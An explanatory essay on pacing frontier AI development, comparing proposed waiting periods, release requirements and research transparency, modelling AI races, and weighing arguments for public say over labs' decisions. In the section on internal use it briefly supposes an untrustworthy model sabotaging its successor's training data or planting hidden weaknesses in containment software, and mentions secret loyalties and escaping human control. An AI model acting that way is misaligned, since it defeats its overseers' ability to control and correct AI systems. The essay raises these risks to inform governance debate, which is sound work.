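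In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His plan had three steps: put outside evaluators inside the companies, have democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlined a law based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

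The limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself for each new model that advances the frontier.

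Patel likes the waiting period but would require the lab to keep the model publicly available during it, for at least 90 days. Labs could take time to build safeguards before the release, and the public version could have stronger safeguards than the internal one. It could also refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, the version for the general public, was also available. Brinton wants a simpler rule that would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

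The most radical proposal is "total research transparency", from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop. It is part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. The model weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. If one country objected to part of the other's research, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

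Cotra would prefer this system to outside auditing but doesn't expect to see it. She thinks it would make rules much easier to enforce, because scientists at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out a violation immediately. It would also make it much harder for a company to give a model secret loyalties, such as a hidden tendency to favor that company.

The table shows how the proposals would affect Heron, the invented model used earlier to explain SB 53. Suppose Heron finishes training on February 1 and goes on sale on July 1.

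| Rule | When Heron may help build its successor | What outsiders learn before July |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose AI's role in research | February 1 | The government learns how the lab uses AI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | February 15 | Nothing extra |
| Amodei's proposed law | Between April 2 and May 2 | Nothing extra from the wait itself |
| Patel's amendment | September 29 | Nothing extra, unless the lab releases Heron sooner |
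| Total research transparency | As soon as the agreed rules allow | Almost everything about how the lab built it |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays add up over several generations of models, but research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two, and on these figures the waiting period would provide only a small part of that.

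### Misuse, secrets and rivals

Patel's amendment is the most exposed to the objection that criminals will misuse released models. But it avoids part of the danger because it doesn't require labs to publish model weights. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw access or update the safeguards. Amodei complains that developers of open-weight models can do neither, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

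The amendment's worse problem is that the 90 days start at release. A lab that wants to use Heron for research would gain two months by selling it in May instead of July, even if the safeguards weren't ready. A regulator would therefore need to set minimum standards for release, or the rule could cause the misuse its critics fear.

Total research transparency would reveal far more research secrets than the other proposals, since that is its purpose. Reporting to the government would reveal fewer, but labs would probably resist that too, for the same reason that Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment. Officials could protect the labs by keeping the reported information secret, but then the public would learn little. A waiting period requires almost no disclosure, and Patel's version would reveal what the model can do but not how the lab trained it.

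Any of the slower options could help rivals that don't follow the same rule. Anthropic could probably wait 14 days on its own without losing much, but it would lose much more by waiting 90 days while OpenAI did not. A federal law would solve that problem among American labs, but not with China. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than America's lead and so would probably require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even the first small step is far too short.

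Enforcement would be difficult because AI helps with research in many ways. Amodei describes a spectrum from making routine calculations more efficient to building a successor model without human help. The law would have to specify, for example, whether engineers could use Heron to fix a bug in a training program. They might also use it for safety research and learn something that makes the next model more capable. And if the rule covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a lab could divide one large improvement into several small ones.

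Outsiders can easily check when a model went on sale, but they need computer logs or evaluators inside the lab to see whether researchers used it earlier. Checking for earlier use is still simpler than judging whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to escape human control. An inspector enforcing a waiting period doesn't need such a method, but an agency deciding whether to lengthen the wait would.

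### Is a model that is too dangerous to release too dangerous for research?

Patel argues that a company can't reasonably withhold a model from the public because it doesn't trust it, then use that model to develop the next generation of AI. An untrustworthy model could tamper with its successor's training data or leave hidden weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. The successor would also be more capable, so any harm could be greater. He thinks a lab must solve all the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model with this work.

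A model can be dangerous because of the people who use it or because of what it does on its own. A model that obeyed every instruction perfectly would be dangerous on public release, since someone could ask it to design a biological weapon, but much less dangerous among a few hundred engineers whom the company has vetted and can monitor. Patel is therefore wrong that a lab must solve all the problems of release before using the model for research, because defenses against determined strangers, though essential for release, are less important inside the company.

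This reply works for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld mainly because of what attackers could have done with it, but not for a model that a company withholds because it can't control it. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now fear that their companies can't control their strongest models. Patel's argument is much stronger for such models, because researchers would be giving an unreliable model access to the systems that produce its successor. A company that keeps a model internal should therefore say which danger led to the decision.

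Labs may also have weaker safeguards on models used internally. Alan Chan, an AI policy researcher, and a colleague told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Safety policies have contributed to this by focusing on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such tests suit products like cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can also cause harm before it has any customers.

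### How openness affects a race

Patel hopes that his amendment would also make labs race less. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a reason to doubt that more information always does so. In their mathematical model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The model has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
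|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ* |
| *μ* | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. If every team chooses its best response to the others, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

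- If no team knows any capability, even its own, *s* = *μ* ÷ (*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own, *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- If every team knows every capability, *s* = the winner's lead ÷ *e*.

In each case, *s* can't exceed 1. In this example, two labs with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 have capabilities of 1.4 (lab A) and 1.0 (lab B). The last column gives the average risk if the labs' capabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 2.

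| What the labs know | A's safety level | Risk of disaster | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.93 | 7% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 0.8 | 20% | 23% |

The risk is highest when both labs know that the race is close. If A took complete care, B could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.6. B values winning at that level at almost 0.6 and a safe victory for A at only 0.5, so it would choose to overtake. A therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.8. B would then have to go below 0.4 to overtake A, and would gain nothing by doing so. If A had a lead of 0.5 or more, it could take complete care without giving B a reason to overtake it.

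Real labs know roughly how capable their own models are, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for disclosure. The difference between them is small and can reverse. With *μ* = 1 and everything else the same, the average risk is 56% if each lab knows only its own capability and 42% if it also knows the other's. Publishing scores such as Model 4's could therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending partly on whether they reveal a narrow or wide lead.

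Disclosing safety practices is different from disclosing capabilities. The teams in the model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. Suppose instead that labs A and B can each see how careful the other is and respond before either finishes. If both take complete care, A wins safely and B gets 0.5. If B becomes less careful, A responds by lowering its own safety level to 0.8, which leaves B with 0.4. B therefore does better by staying careful, and the risk falls from 20% to zero.

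This works only if the disclosures are accurate and arrive in time for the other lab to react. Inspectors inside both companies could help, but an annual report would probably come too late. B must also prefer a safe victory for A to a disaster. If *e* = 1, B gets nothing even if A wins safely, so it loses nothing by neglecting safety, and A's ability to see what B is doing would not stop it.

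## Should the public have a say in company decisions?

For now, each lab decides for itself when its staff may use a new model to build the next one. A few founders, directors and trustees, none of them elected by the public, have the final say on such decisions.

### Who holds the power now

Anthropic's control structure became public on October 26, 2026, when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The public can buy ordinary shares, but Anthropic warns in the filing that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

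By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1% follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, who then decide the outcome. The founders lose this voting power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

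The trust has five seats and four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose new trustees themselves, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

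In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. (Anthropic is one too.) The charity that oversees OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company's shares and the power to appoint and remove its directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities on the public's behalf, and they set conditions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, up to halting a release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

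These conditions give two elected officials more control over OpenAI than any comparable official has over Anthropic. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation was a weak check on the company. And a power to halt releases may not help with a model the company never plans to release.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

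Companies often say they are democratising AI when they make it easier to use. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings of the phrase:

| What a company shares | Example | Who decides whether to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone can use Claude Fable | The company |
| Development | Outsiders can download and modify an open-weight model | The company |
| Profits | Anthropic put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund | The company |
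| Governance | A legislature or citizens' panel rules on whether a lab may release a model | People outside the company |

Seger and colleagues argue that sharing use, development or profits isn't good in itself. Few people need an AI tool for discovering drugs, for example, and someone could use it to design poisons. If the public would rather restrict such a tool, giving everyone access overrides their wishes. They put governance first because it lets people decide how widely to share the other three. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues similarly that wider access achieves only part of what democracy is for.

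Patel's proposal to make labs release a model before using it for research would let more people use the model, but it would not give the public any say in whether the lab should build it. Similarly, Anthropic's stock market listing lets people buy a share of the profits but almost none of the control.

### Those affected should have a say

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes a basic intuition about democracy, that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Applied to AI labs, it gives this argument:

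1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Labs' decisions about frontier models affect nearly everyone's interests.
3. So nearly everyone should have a say in those decisions.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, shows how broadly the first premise applies. Whom a decision affects depends on which options are considered, and somebody has to choose those options. A lab's choice between releasing a model in May or July mainly affects its customers and rivals, but the choice may affect everyone if the lab also considers never building the model. Goodin therefore thinks we should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, he also considers alternatives, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders.

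*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but objects that this version can't tell us where to draw the boundary of an electorate. It also points out that a right based on interests need not be equal. A translator whose job a new model could replace has more at stake than a retiree, so the principle might give the translator more votes.

The first premise also seems false in everyday cases. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but none of them is entitled to vote on it. Being affected matters more when a decision threatens something a person has a right to, such as safety. *Defining the demos* argues that we should respond to such threats by limiting what decision-makers may do. It also argues that a group may run its own affairs but should not harm outsiders.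 On this view, the public needs laws that stop labs from endangering people more than it needs a vote inside the labs.

### Nobody should face a grave risk without consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

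The Statement itself is a demand and gives no detailed argument, but we can reconstruct one:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a grave risk.
3. The public has not consented.
4. So companies should not build superintelligence unless the public consents.

The first premise can't apply to every risk of death, because ordinary life would stop. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without asking them. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 0.015% of the world's population. But a 1% chance of superintelligence killing everyone would expose each person to as much risk as more than 60 years of traffic. Most people also benefit from roads, and elected governments set the speed limits. One signer of the Statement makes a similar point in *The perpetual technological cage*, writing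 that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the gains.

Consent also can't mean that every single person agrees. If each resident of a city of 100,000 had a 99.99% chance of saying yes, the chance of a unanimous yes would be:

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.005%

"Public buy-in" must therefore mean a collective decision. But when a majority votes to accept a risk, the minority hasn't consented to it the way a patient consents to surgery. If the minority has to accept the result, it is because the procedure was fair. So an argument that begins with consent ends up supporting democratic authorization, and the Statement doesn't specify what would count as authorization. An opinion poll would be a poor test, since support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers.

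People who expect AI to cure diseases rightly object that delay also harms people, including cancer patients who never agreed to wait longer for a cure. That is a serious reason not to wait, but a society that waits can still build superintelligence later, while one that builds it and loses control may not get another chance.

Experts disagree about the second premise, and the risk might be far below 1%. The argument therefore supports giving the public a say in steps toward superintelligence, but provides little support for a public say in chatbot prices or the design of coding tools.

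### Firms that govern people need legitimacy

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares employers to governments. Employers give orders and punish employees for disobeying, and sometimes for what they do outside work. If those who govern should answer to the people they govern, then employers should answer to their employees.

González-Ricoy's *Firms, States, and Democracy* examines a general version of this reasoning, which holds that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a firm. Critics reply that firms differ importantly from states because they can't use physical force, their authority covers less of a person's life, and employees can leave. Defenders answer that leaving can cause serious hardship, and that most people who quit one boss soon have another.

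The comparison doesn't fit AI labs well. Their engineers are well paid and in demand, so they can leave more easily than most workers. The public can't escape the risks a lab takes, but it doesn't take orders from the lab. The argument therefore supports giving a vote to employees who can already leave, but not to most of the people at risk.

Employees might still be a useful check on behalf of everyone else. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras has proposed a "bicameral" firm, in which workers' and investors' representatives must both approve major decisions. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* connects her proposal with the idea that a firm should serve everyone it affects, and warns that the two sides could deadlock. Some deadlock might be welcome in a dangerous field. Lab employees understand the models, and more than 1,200 of them were worried enough to sign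 July's letter about the pace of development. But many also own shares that would gain from faster progress, so they are imperfect representatives of people who don't.

### Those who hold power owe an explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern others must be able to explain how they do it. By governing he means setting and enforcing the rules of an institution, so technology companies can govern as well as states. His argument has four steps:

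1. When the stakes are high, people may govern others only by proper procedures and with the community's authorization, unless some extremely valuable goal requires otherwise.
2. The community must be able to check that they meet both conditions.
3. It can do so only if those in power can explain their decisions.
4. So those in power owe the community an explanation.

Lazar supports the second step by imagining a town that secretly appoints 100 residents to enforce its litter rules and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give this person authority, because you have no way to check that they have it. The unpublished federal framework for reviewing AI models has a similar problem, because a small lab or an ordinary citizen can't check whether officials are following it.

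Lazar wants the explanation to let a reasonably competent citizen tell how the system makes decisions, who is responsible and who authorized them. It doesn't have to cover every decision or the inner workings of a model. Where secrecy is necessary, as in the military, those in power can explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting. This would let a lab protect its trade secrets but not hide its decision procedure from everyone.

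Publishing more documents would not be enough, because the first step also requires authorization. A full account of how Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally would show that nobody outside the company had authorized it. Lazar argues that customers' acceptance of a company's terms of service is not enough either, because customers can't accept burdens on behalf of other people, and agreement means little when someone has no reasonable alternative.

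Lazar's argument works best for the rules that labs set for the public, such as which requests a chatbot refuses. A lab that uses a model for its own research sets no rules for outsiders. The lab may still greatly change their prospects, which Lazar counts as power over them, but his strictest requirements apply to governing. The argument from grave risk applies more directly to research.

### Owners' rights and freedom of enterprise

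Defenders of free enterprise can argue from premises that most people accept:

1. People may use their own money and labor as they like, as long as they respect other people's rights.
2. Founders, investors and employees built the labs with their own money and labor.
3. So outsiders have no right to direct a lab that respects their rights.

This explains why a newspaper's readers don't elect its editor. A public vote on every product would also make it hard to try unpopular ideas, some of which turn out well. Investors knew the terms when they bought Anthropic's stock, so the founders' large share of the vote doesn't wrong them.

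González-Ricoy considers a stronger claim, that only the people who supply a firm's capital should have a say in how it operates. The comparison with the state casts doubt on this, because democracies don't give more votes to people who pay more tax. But investors choose to contribute and taxpayers don't, so owners can reasonably say that the cases differ.

The first premise protects labs only as long as they respect other people's rights. A landowner may build an ugly house, but may not store even their own explosives beside a school. Owners' rights therefore give labs wide freedom to set prices, hire staff and choose a chatbot's tone, but not to put strangers at grave risk. They also allow ordinary safety laws, which restrict what owners do without putting anyone else in charge of the firm.

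### Leave it to existing institutions

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for this participation is weak because it doesn't respond to a real need for legitimacy. He also argues that it duplicates existing governance, creates injustices by using a lot of resources, leads people to overlook moral problems, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

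Public consultation has limits. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program needs a remedy, such as a court order, more than an invitation to a meeting about algorithms. If labs held public consultations on everything, people with free time and strong opinions would probably dominate them.

The objection that a public say would duplicate existing institutions depends on what those institutions can do. Legislatures can already pass AI laws, but no American law gives an official a clear power to stop a lab from using a model internally. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For AI labs, this might require an agency with published rules, the power to inspect, and hearings where companies can appeal. That would be a substantial change even without citizen panels.

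In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) examine eight common arguments against democratizing AI and conclude that each rests on a misconception. They also concede that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Himmelreich could accept much of what its supporters want if they meant stronger democratic control of government regulators.

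### Voters know too little

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters with jurors. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. Most voters are badly informed because one vote almost never changes an election, so they have little reason to study. This argument implies that they should not make decisions about frontier AI, and the surveys of what people know about how chatbots work give it some support.

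A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows why knowledge matters. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer:

| Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 45% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% |

A majority vote does much worse than any one voter if the voters are slightly misinformed, and much better if they are slightly well-informed. A briefing that raised each person's chance of being right from 45% to 55% would therefore make voting a good way to decide instead of a bad one. This favors a briefed panel over a referendum. Panel members also have more reason to study the issue, as the Cambridge review board did, because one vote in 101 matters far more than one in 100 million.

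But whether a benefit is worth a risk is partly a question of values. An essay from Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, argues that good collective decisions about AI need people's values as well as technical expertise. An engineer may be better than a nurse at estimating the chance of an accident, but has no special authority on how large a chance is acceptable.

The labs also have trouble meeting Brennan's standard. OpenAI's responders saw warning signs before the July break-in and let testing continue, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its judgments about its own models are subjective. If high-stakes decisions require competence, a company shouldn't get to certify its own competence. Lazar would add that competence isn't enough, since people have reason to object even to a wise dictator.

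### Speed, rivals and a worldwide public

Public decisions take time, and frontier models improve quickly. If one lab waits for a vote while a less careful rival continues, the public may lose both its influence over the technology and the benefits. Anthropic takes this worry seriously in its stock market filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan doesn't succeed. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does.

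This is a good reason not to give the public a binding vote at only one lab. As with a waiting period, a national rule would leave only the problem of Chinese rivals. The harm it did would depend on how long it delayed American labs and how close behind the Chinese labs were.

Public deliberation need not take long. The Cambridge board met twice a week for four months, or about 35 times. A panel that met five days a week could hold as many sessions in seven weeks, which would fit within the 60-day wait Amodei has proposed. It would help to train the panel's members before a lab had a model ready for them to judge.

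The affected public also extends far beyond any one country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly fair American vote would leave out most of the people who might bear the consequences. Seger and colleagues suggest putting some questions to a small group drawn by lot from the whole world, and Landemore and Tang's global assembly would work in a similar way. Such a group could represent people better than any national vote, but it would have no police or courts, so governments would have to enforce its decisions.

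Every way of making the decision, including leaving it to the company, has trouble representing the people affected worldwide. Anthropic's founders and trustees represent far fewer of those people than Congress does. An American law would be incomplete, but it could still protect people in other countries by limiting the risks that labs impose on anyone.

### One decision: may Heron help build its successor?

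Suppose the lab that built Heron, the invented model, wants to use it for automated AI research. Each argument supports a different response:

| Argument | What it mainly supports | What should happen with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Those affected should have a say | Legislation, with disclosure | The lab keeps within safety limits set by law |
| No grave risk without consent | A binding say | The lab waits for public authorization if this use could lead to superintelligence |
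| Firms need legitimacy as states do | A binding say for employees | The lab's staff can veto the plan |
| Those in power owe an explanation | Disclosure | The lab explains how it decides, with the secret parts going to representatives |
| Owners' rights | Legislation against endangering others | The lab decides, within those limits |
| Existing institutions are enough | Legislation and better agencies | A regulator applies published rules |
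| Voters know too little | Decisions by informed people | No referendum, but perhaps a briefed panel |
| Speed and foreign rivals | One quick procedure for every lab | No long public process at this lab alone |
| The public is worldwide | International agreement | American approval is not enough on its own |

Disclosure has the widest support. Even someone who thinks owners should decide can accept that the state needs to know if owners are endangering others, and someone who thinks voters are ignorant has a reason to want them better informed. The best objection is that disclosure could expose security details and trade secrets, but Lazar's secure briefings would largely address this.

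The case for a binding public say depends mainly on how dangerous Heron's work would be. If engineers use it to fix bugs in a training program, the risk from that one task is probably tiny, and a public vote on it would be absurd. But small risks add up. Suppose labs build ten generations of models this way, and each generation adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe:

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%

A series of steps could carry a total risk of almost 5% even if no single step carried a risk above 1%. A law that required public consent only for steps above 1% would never apply to that series. If the public waited for one obviously dangerous step, it might never get a chance to object.

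It would therefore make more sense to ask the public about the rule than about each use of Heron. Lazar similarly thinks people often need to judge a system of decisions more than any single decision. Congress could decide how much automated AI research to allow, at what level of capability a lab must stop for approval, and what evidence the lab must provide. A regulator could then apply the rule to Heron within weeks. Letting Heron design its successor with little human help would need approval, though bug fixes might not.

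If Congress passed such a rule, elected representatives would give or withhold authorization on the public's behalf. Ordinary legislation can therefore give the public a binding say, as long as someone outside the lab has the power to refuse. SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the lab that power.

These arguments are compatible with giving elected representatives, rather than a panel of citizens, the final word. Panel members need no campaign donations and can spend weeks on one subject, but voters can't remove them if they decide badly. A reasonable compromise would require a panel to publish its advice before Congress sets the rule, and Congress to explain any departure from that advice.

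Employees have a separate claim, which public authorization would not satisfy. An engineer who thinks Heron is unsafe should be able to refuse to work with it and warn the regulator without losing their job. This protects the public too, because the regulator can't rule on a use of Heron that it doesn't know about.
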